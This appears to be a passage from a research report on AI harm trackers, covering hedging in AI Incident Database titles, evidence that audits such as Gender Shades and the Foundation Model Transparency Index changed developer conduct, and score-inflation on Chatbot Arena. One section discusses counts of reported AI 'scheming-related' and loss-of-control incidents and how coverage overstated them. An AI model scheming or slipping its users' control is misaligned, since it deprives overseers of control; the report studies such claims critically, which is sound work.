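In a dispute over authenticity, thousands of people may have watched a video, and the only doubt is whether AI made it. The guide warns that a detection tool's output may not be enough to settle that. In Incident 1495 on Atherton's list, for example, Grok reportedly classified a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as a deepfake during rumours about the Iran war. An editor who trusted Grok would have made the same mistake in the record. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved,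 editors have to revise the record and may remove it from the incident collection.

Some titles need two hedges. Incident 1472 concerns a fraud ring in Ahmedabad, India, that "Reportedly Used Purportedly AI-Generated Deepfakes". "Reportedly" covers the fraud, and "purportedly" covers the claim that AI made the images.

The guide also defines "implicated" narrowly, to mean that an AI system played an important part in the chain of events that led to the alleged harm. The word does not mean that the system was solely responsible, that its developer acted unlawfully or that anyone has proved a defect. If a scammer clones a voice with a product that works as designed, the product is still implicated.

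Under the guide, editors may not guess who developed a system, whether from a law firm's client list, the visual style of an image, or which product is most popular. If the sources don't name a developer, editors can enter a general class such as "generative AI developers" or leave the company out.

If editors guessed an incident's developer based on popularity, they would risk a false accusation and distort the database. Suppose 60 of 100 incidents with a known developer involve one popular company, and editors assign it another 50 incidents whose developer is unknown. Its share would rise from 60% to 73% without any new evidence against it.

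### Three jobs for a hedge

Trackers may hedge to show how uncertain a measurement is, to attribute a claim to whoever made it, or to reduce their own legal risk. Readers can often tell which purpose a hedge serves by asking what would let the tracker remove it.

Dai and colleagues, who run AI Watchman, wrote that refusals on abortion "did likely increase" in September 2025. The word "likely" expresses statistical uncertainty, and they could have dropped it if they had sent the same prompts many times before and after the rise.

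They also wrote that GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel were "perhaps related to" concern over the war in Gaza. Because the doubt is about the cause, they would need evidence from inside OpenAI, not more runs, to remove that "perhaps". On abortion, they wrote that they "can only speculate why moderation policies may have changed". Even this wording is a little ambiguous, since a reader could take it to mean that the policies did change and only the reason is unknown.

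The paper's abstract is worded less carefully. It reports evidence that AI Watchman can detect "changes in company policies, even those not publicly announced", but the system detects changes in refusals, and a new policy is only one possible reason for them. Many people read only the abstract, so it should have kept the distinction.

"Reportedly" attributes a claim to a source. An editor can delete it after finding a court order or an admission that establishes the event, but not because more websites have repeated the story. In a title about a pending lawsuit, "allegedly" often both marks the claim as the plaintiff's and lowers the risk of a defamation suit. The guide justifies its rules by accuracy and does not discuss defamation. The legal protection is limited, because American law can hold publishers liable for repeating someone else's false accusation.

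The OECD's incident monitor carries a disclaimer that its information "should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD". This mainly protects the institution. The disclaimer appears whether an entry is right or wrong, so it does not help readers judge the entry.

The OECD monitor's "[AI generated]" labels are more useful, because readers can see that a machine wrote the text, but the text often lacks hedges. One entry covers an article reporting that Barclays' greater use of AI made some work more efficient and led to a 5% cut in its workforce. The entry describes this as "a direct use of AI causing harm". Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an editor would have had to attribute the link between AI and the job cuts to whoever claimed it.

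MIT's incident tracker has a more informative warning below its charts. It says that a language model assigned the labels, that some of them probably differ from what experts would choose, and that readers should treat trends as "indicative" and check them. It also mentions bias in which incidents people report, but it doesn't indicate how large the errors might be.

According to the same warning, the tool agrees with experts about as much as two experts agree with each other. That is limited reassurance, because the two experts in MIT's pilot study often disagreed about how serious the harm was.

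Above the warning, MIT states that 5% of reported incidents would fall in the highest risk class and are "therefore prohibited under the EU AI Act". This draws a legal conclusion from a label assigned by a language model, and the models in the pilot did worst at this classification. Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of the mistakes put the risk level too high and 57% put it too low, so the true share could be above or below 5%. An accurate wording would be "A language model placed 5% of incidents in the highest risk class".

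### One finding at five levels

AI Watchman's result on Israel, which rests on about ten Wikipedia pages, is an example of how the right wording depends on the level of the claim. The overstated versions in the middle column below were written for this example.

| Level of claim | Too strong | What the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
| An output occurred | ChatGPT won't talk about Israel | In the round dated September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1 refused, through OpenAI's API, to repeat about six of ten Wikipedia pages on Israel's global image |
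| One rate differs from another | GPT-4.1 now refuses three times as often on Israel | GPT-4.1 refused about two of the ten pages on August 18 and six on September 1, a difference that could be due to chance |
| The served system changed | OpenAI altered GPT-4.1 in late August | The rise may reflect a change in the served system, but there are no repeated runs to confirm it |
| Something caused the change | Ceasefire talks made GPT-4.1 more restrictive | The rise coincided with news coverage of ceasefire talks, and its cause is unknown |
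| The developer intended the change | OpenAI censored material on Israel under political pressure | OpenAI announced no such change, and the refusals do not show what anyone there intended |

The second row mentions chance because Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17 for two refusals in ten against six in ten.

The first row needs no "allegedly" or "reportedly". Saved replies prove that the refusals happened, and either word would make that look doubtful.

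Trackers can make stronger claims when they have better evidence. After the 100 repeat runs on abortion, a tracker could write that GPT-4.1 refused every time to repeat "History of abortion", but it still could not write that OpenAI had told the model to refuse.

### When almost every title has a hedge

The best argument for hedging is that the editors of the AI Incident Database cannot investigate each event, and a false accusation can damage a person or company long after a correction. Hedging adds only a word or two to a title. But if nearly every title contains a hedge, readers cannot use it to tell strong evidence from weak.

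Of the 122 titles numbered 1471 to 1592 in Atherton's list, 116 (95%) hedge with some form of "report", "allege" or "purport". The database also has a field called "alleged developer", so it lists OpenAI as the alleged developer of ChatGPT even though nobody disputes that OpenAI developed it.

Trackers sometimes word similar evidence differently. In Incident 1576, lawyers were "Sanctioned Over Court-Identified AI-Generated Citations". In Incident 1533, four lawyers were "Reportedly Sanctioned After Purportedly AI-Related Hallucinated Citations". The editor of Incident 1533 may have had only a news story to work from, and the court may have said less about AI. But a court's sanction is an official act that an editor can usually confirm, so "reportedly" makes the sanction sound less certain than it probably is.

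The database's title for the Sullivan & Cromwell case also has a hedge that the guide's example title lacks. In the list, the firm "Reportedly Filed" a motion with AI-generated errors, while in the guide the motion "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors". The list came out in August, before the new version of the guide, and Atherton notes that editors may revise some titles later.

Trackers can also hedge the wrong part of a sentence. A roundup from the AI Incident Database describes an Argentine court that "allegedly annulled a conviction" after a judge "purportedly used ChatGPT without disclosure". The judge's use of ChatGPT may well need a hedge, but an editor could check the annulment against the court's ruling instead of hedging it.

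"Court-identified" is a better hedge than "reportedly" because readers can see who made the judgement. "Police say" and "a lawsuit claims" would also make the source clear in other titles. The guide lists "allegedly", "reportedly" and "purportedly" together without matching each to a kind of source, so a claim marked "reportedly" could come from a detailed investigation or a single social media post.

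### From the paper to the headline

In the Loss of Control Observatory's work, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents. The term covers some behaviour that "does not itself meet the definition of scheming", a distinction that is lost if the term is shortened to "scheming".

The American news site Common Dreams reported that the researchers had found "nearly 700 incidents of scheming". By dropping "related" from "scheming-related", it presented a count of a broad category as a count of the covert, misaligned behaviour that makes scheming alarming.

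The paper made that mistake easier by leaving "related" out of its subtitle, which refers to "detecting real-world AI scheming incidents". Its glossary also calls posts that pass the first screening "incident reports", which "may or may not be credible", but calls those that also pass the scoring stage "incidents", once duplicates are removed. Passing the scoring stage is a reason to take a post more seriously, but the evidence is still usually a screenshot from a user.

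The description of the Observatory's count for July 2026 changed in a similar way in two articles that The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, published on August 29. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) leaves "reported" out of its headline but refers in the text to "more than 300 reported incidents". *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) opens with "more than 300 cases of AI systems slipping their users' control" and only mentions in the next paragraph that the data come from users' posts on X.

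The OECD's monitor then processed coverage of the July figures. Its summary kept the word "reported", but its explanation of why the story counts as an incident refers to "multiple realized harms caused by AI systems". The posts behind those figures had only suggested misbehaviour.

Some coverage included the caveats. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian article, repeats in its last paragraph the Observatory's warning that its figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to post about problems. The article says in its headline that cases doubled in a month, but in its first sentence that they "almost doubled".

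A writer can drop a qualifier within a single sentence. In a Time article about the AI Incident Database, Booth (2026) first describes a rise in "reports of AI-related incidents", then says in the same sentence that "incidents" passed the previous year's total. The headline, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, also omits "reports". Later in the article, Atherton explains that the rise partly reflects closer media attention.

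Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) uses figures from the same database and keeps "reported" in its title, so anyone who copies the title also copies the qualification. Trackers could make their qualifications more likely to be repeated by including them in the name of what they count. "Posts showing possible scheming" would be harder for a headline writer to shorten misleadingly than "scheming-related incidents".

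### How readers take hedges

Experiments in other fields suggest that a hedge can fail even when readers see it. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981) found that headlines phrased as questions about whether someone was involved in wrongdoing hurt readers' impressions of that person almost as much as headlines that asserted it. If "allegedly" works the same way, a company named in an incident title may get little benefit from the hedge.

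Readers may take a probability word to mean something other than what the writer intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but readers tended to give lower figures. Their answers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range. This supports giving counts, such as "six of ten pages", instead of an adverb.

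Neither experiment concerned AI trackers or tested the word "allegedly", so they offer only indirect evidence about incident titles. A tracker could test this directly and cheaply by showing different groups of readers the same title with "reportedly", with "court-identified" or with no hedge, and asking them how certain they are that the event happened and how much they blame the company.

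## Whether trackers change what developers do

A tracker has an effect if it leads a developer to do something that the developer would otherwise have done later or not at all. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the tracker, so researchers have to estimate it.

The simplest estimate of a tracker's effect compares the developer's conduct before and after the tracker published its findings. Suppose a tracker reports in January that a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline in 20% of its answers, and by July the rate is 8%. The developer may have fixed the problem because of the report, or it may have released a better model it had been building for a year. If the tracker singled out this chatbot because its January result was unusually bad, the next result would also tend to be better by chance.

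A comparison group helps separate these explanations. If the tracker also measured similar chatbots without publishing their results, and their error rate fell from 20% to 14%, then about 6 points of the published chatbots' 12-point drop would probably have happened without the report. The report may explain the other 6. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the report. It underestimates the report's effect if the unnamed companies also read the report and fixed their products.

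### The Gender Shades follow-up

The strongest early evidence comes from tests of face-analysis software. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that classify faces as male or female. All three made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018, in a study called Gender Shades.

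*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups (darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Overall error in August 2018 |
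|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 | 8.7% |

In August 2018, the gap averaged about 7 points at the three companies named in the first audit and 27 points at the other two. All three had released new versions of their software, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades in their announcements. The three companies' largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the study had drawn attention to.

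A major weakness of the design is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's gap had fallen from 50 points to 31 over the same period, the improvement at the named companies would look much less remarkable. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot compare rates of improvement. They also studied only five companies and did not assign them to the two groups at random. They added Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the first audit had also affected it.

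Even so, two of the named companies cited the audit, so it very probably influenced what the named companies fixed and when. The size of the effect is unknown. Future trackers could estimate it with little extra work by testing a few extra companies at the start and withholding those results until the second round, although this would delay a warning to those companies' customers.

The follow-up also showed why outsiders should repeat a test themselves. IBM reported that its new version made errors on 3.46% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

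### Fixing only what the audit measured

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities. By then the follow-up study had named Amazon, but no audit had covered Clarifai. The tasks included guessing a person's age to within eight years. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

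| Company | Gap in classifying gender | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Amazon's gap on gender was 31.4 points in August 2018 and half a point in a later test, after a study had named the company. The later test used different photographs, of celebrities, which may have been easier. That could explain only part of the change, because Clarifai still had a 19-point gap on the same celebrities.

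The age results are less encouraging. Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed the gap on gender classification, the task the audits measured, but each still had a gap of about 29 points on guessing age, which the audits had not covered. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that outsiders test in public. The comparison is rough, because guessing age is harder than classifying gender and leaves more room for a gap. There is also no earlier measurement of the age gaps, so they may have been larger before.

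Many critics opposed police use of facial recognition no matter how accurate it was. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least for a time. These decisions changed the companies' conduct far more than a software update did, but they came during nationwide protests over racial equity, so nobody can say how much the audits contributed, if at all.

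### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored companies in three editions, so it can show whether they disclose more after being scored. The average was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025 (some summaries give 40). The scoring methods and the list of companies changed between editions, so the rise and fall in the average may not mean that companies became much more open and then much less so.

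For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information about ten companies. For the second, six months later, 14 companies wrote their own reports on the same 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each during the process, and concludes that the Index "likely contributes" to greater transparency.

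For those disclosures, the evidence is stronger than "likely" implies. The companies published them in reports written at the Index's request, and few would have had another reason to answer those questions that spring. But a company can publish a fact without changing how it builds models. Several companies, for instance, used their reports to clarify that they did not use human labour to create training data, and others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

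The fall in 2025 needs closer analysis. Wan and colleagues report enough figures to compare eight of the nine companies that appear in both editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
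| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |
| Average | 52.9 | 47.1 | −5.8 | |

The average for these eight companies fell by about 6 points, compared with 17 for the Index as a whole. The ninth, AI21 Labs, also fell, to 66 in 2025. No company scored above 85 in 2024, so it fell by at most 19 points. With it included, the average drop would be between 5 and 7 points.

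Changes in the list of companies therefore explain roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 points. The five that dropped out had averaged between 60 and 65, judging from the published averages.

Most of the remaining fall comes from the two companies that stopped writing their own reports. The six companies in the table that wrote one in both years averaged almost the same score, 52.8 in 2024 and 52.2 in 2025. Mistral's low score is also partly due to a real loss of openness, because the researchers scored a model with public weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

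The researchers also changed most of the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, such as saying that it generates text. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points.

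Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped disclosing facts that they had published a year earlier. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting how much computing power and energy it used for training. These examples are better evidence than the averages because they compare answers to the same question. Any pressure the Index puts on companies was too weak to prevent these omissions.

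Six companies appear in all three editions. Their average rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, mostly because AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon gained 27. This rise has no comparison group. Ten other companies contacted in 2025, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply and received no score, so nobody knows whether they became more open over the same period.

### Why large companies end up in the middle

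Five companies in the 2025 edition (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. They scored between 31 and 46, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to lead.

The scores over time fit this idea. Amazon had 12 points in 2023, the fewest of the companies that appear in every edition, and has scored around 40 since. Meta had the most in 2023, with 54, and later lost its lead. If the idea is right, a scorecard pushes companies out of last place but has little effect once they reach the middle.

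Other explanations also fit the evidence. Part of Amazon's rise came from the switch to company reports, which made it easier for every company to earn points. The five companies also face similar copyright lawsuits and compete for the same customers, so they have similar reasons to withhold information about training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' answers.

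xAI is an awkward case for the theory. It is a prominent company and scored 14, tied for last, so the risk of embarrassment evidently did not move it much. Interviews with the employees who decide what to disclose would test the idea better than another year of scores.

### Individual responses to outside findings

Individual cases can provide better causal evidence than averages if a document connects the company's action to what outsiders found.

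The best recent example concerns what companies disclose about protecting model weights from theft. Most of the companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of the 13 companies described their security measures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure how much disclosure improved. But Wan and colleagues say that the Index led some companies to disclose their measures, and the evidence for this is strong because some did so while answering the Index's questions. There is no evidence that any of these companies also improved its security.

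The evidence is moderate for Claude Code. Anthropic reversed a change five days after Laurenzo's complaint and later thanked users for their reports, but it had been looking into similar complaints for a month.

Timing is weak evidence of a tracker's influence when the company was going to publish the document anyway. Google released the model card for Gemini 2.5 late. Criticism may have sped up its release, but the card may also have just taken longer to finish than the model. To show an effect, a tracker would need evidence such as a statement from Google that it had brought the date forward. Timing would be more persuasive if companies regularly published missing documents within days of a tracker's report and rarely did so at other times.

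Success stories also overstate trackers' influence, because trackers and journalists have more reason to publicise findings that got a response than findings that did not. Several providers, for example, neither confirmed nor denied the changes that log probability tracking had detected in their models. A tracker could correct for this by publishing a log of every finding it sends to a company, with the date and any reply. Readers could then see what share of findings led to a change.

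### Responses in the AI Incident Database

The tagged responses in the AI Incident Database are somewhat like this log, but Richards and colleagues found that about 97% of them did not meet the database's own definition of a response. The database defines a response as a public, official statement from the developer or deployer. One incident had 28 tagged reports, while 25 incidents had one each.

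In the few official statements, companies said they intended to learn and improve, but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently. One statement came from the operator of a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre, and another from Google after its Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate images. When journalists or regulators asked for comment, companies often blamed someone else. After a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

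These responses are not evidence that the database influenced anyone, because the companies were reacting to the incident or its press coverage, and the editors recorded the reaction afterwards. For example, Microsoft published its blog post about the chatbot Tay in 2016, two years before work on the database began.

One of the clearer changes in conduct came from a deployer, the Detroit police, who changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The lawsuit is a much more likely cause than the database entries. Researchers could look for evidence of the database's own effect in documents that cite its entries when explaining engineering decisions. Such documents are usually internal, so the database may have influenced some products without outsiders knowing.

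### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27 versions

A company that cares about its rank can improve its product or look for another way to raise its score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

Chatbot Arena, a website that later became LMArena and then Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports teams. If one model scores d points more than another, it should win about this share of their contests:

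1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points to about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

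Picking the best of several scores raises a model's rank partly through luck. Each score contains random error because it depends on a limited number of votes. If a company enters ten identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

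Arena replied that the two scores are not substantially different because their confidence intervals overlap. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, since a company that publishes the higher score still gains from the random difference. Arena's better argument is that this gain fades towards zero as people keep voting after the release. It calculates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

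Singh and colleagues overstated the size of the boost. They say in one part of their paper that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from a simulation. Arena rightly objects that they depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose.

Companies can also gain by picking a version that voters really prefer, and new votes will not remove that advantage. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered different versions of a larger Cohere model, and the best scored 38 points higher than the worst. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies match people's preferences.

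Whether they are right depends on what readers take the ranking to mean. A version that Arena's visitors prefer may be no better at writing code or answering medical questions. Singh and colleagues tested this by training models on different amounts of data from the site. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks hardly benefited.

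Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. The experiment does show that a company could raise this kind of score a great deal without making its model much better at anything else, though not that any company trained its models this way.

The clearest real case is Llama 4. Meta entered an "experimental" version that it had customised to appeal to human voters, not the version people could download. After users asked questions, the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version to the site. Until then, anyone who chose Llama 4 for its rank was relying on a different model's score.

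*The Leaderboard Illusion* has many authors who work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. The conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the paper's claims of favouritism, which Arena denies. The argument about picking the best score follows from the statistics, so it does not depend on trusting Cohere.

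### What changed on the leaderboard

The study changed how the site works. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models and to label some new scores "provisional", and the policy that LMArena (2025) published on May 27 includes both changes. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, its model's score stays provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after its release. The site also promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard so that outsiders can reproduce it.

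The site did not adopt the two changes that would have limited private testing most. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on how many versions a company can test at a time, such as three. Under the May policy, companies still receive the results of unreleased models privately, and the only limit on how many they can test is the site's capacity. A company that tests exactly ten versions also avoids the provisional label.

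These are changes by the people who run a ranking, and neither the study nor the reply shows that Meta or any other developer now behaves differently. LMArena could remove the element of luck by basing a model's public score only on votes cast after its release. Companies could still tune a model to please voters. Detecting that requires testing the released model on tasks its developer did not expect, as Raji and colleagues did when they asked facial analysis software to guess people's ages.
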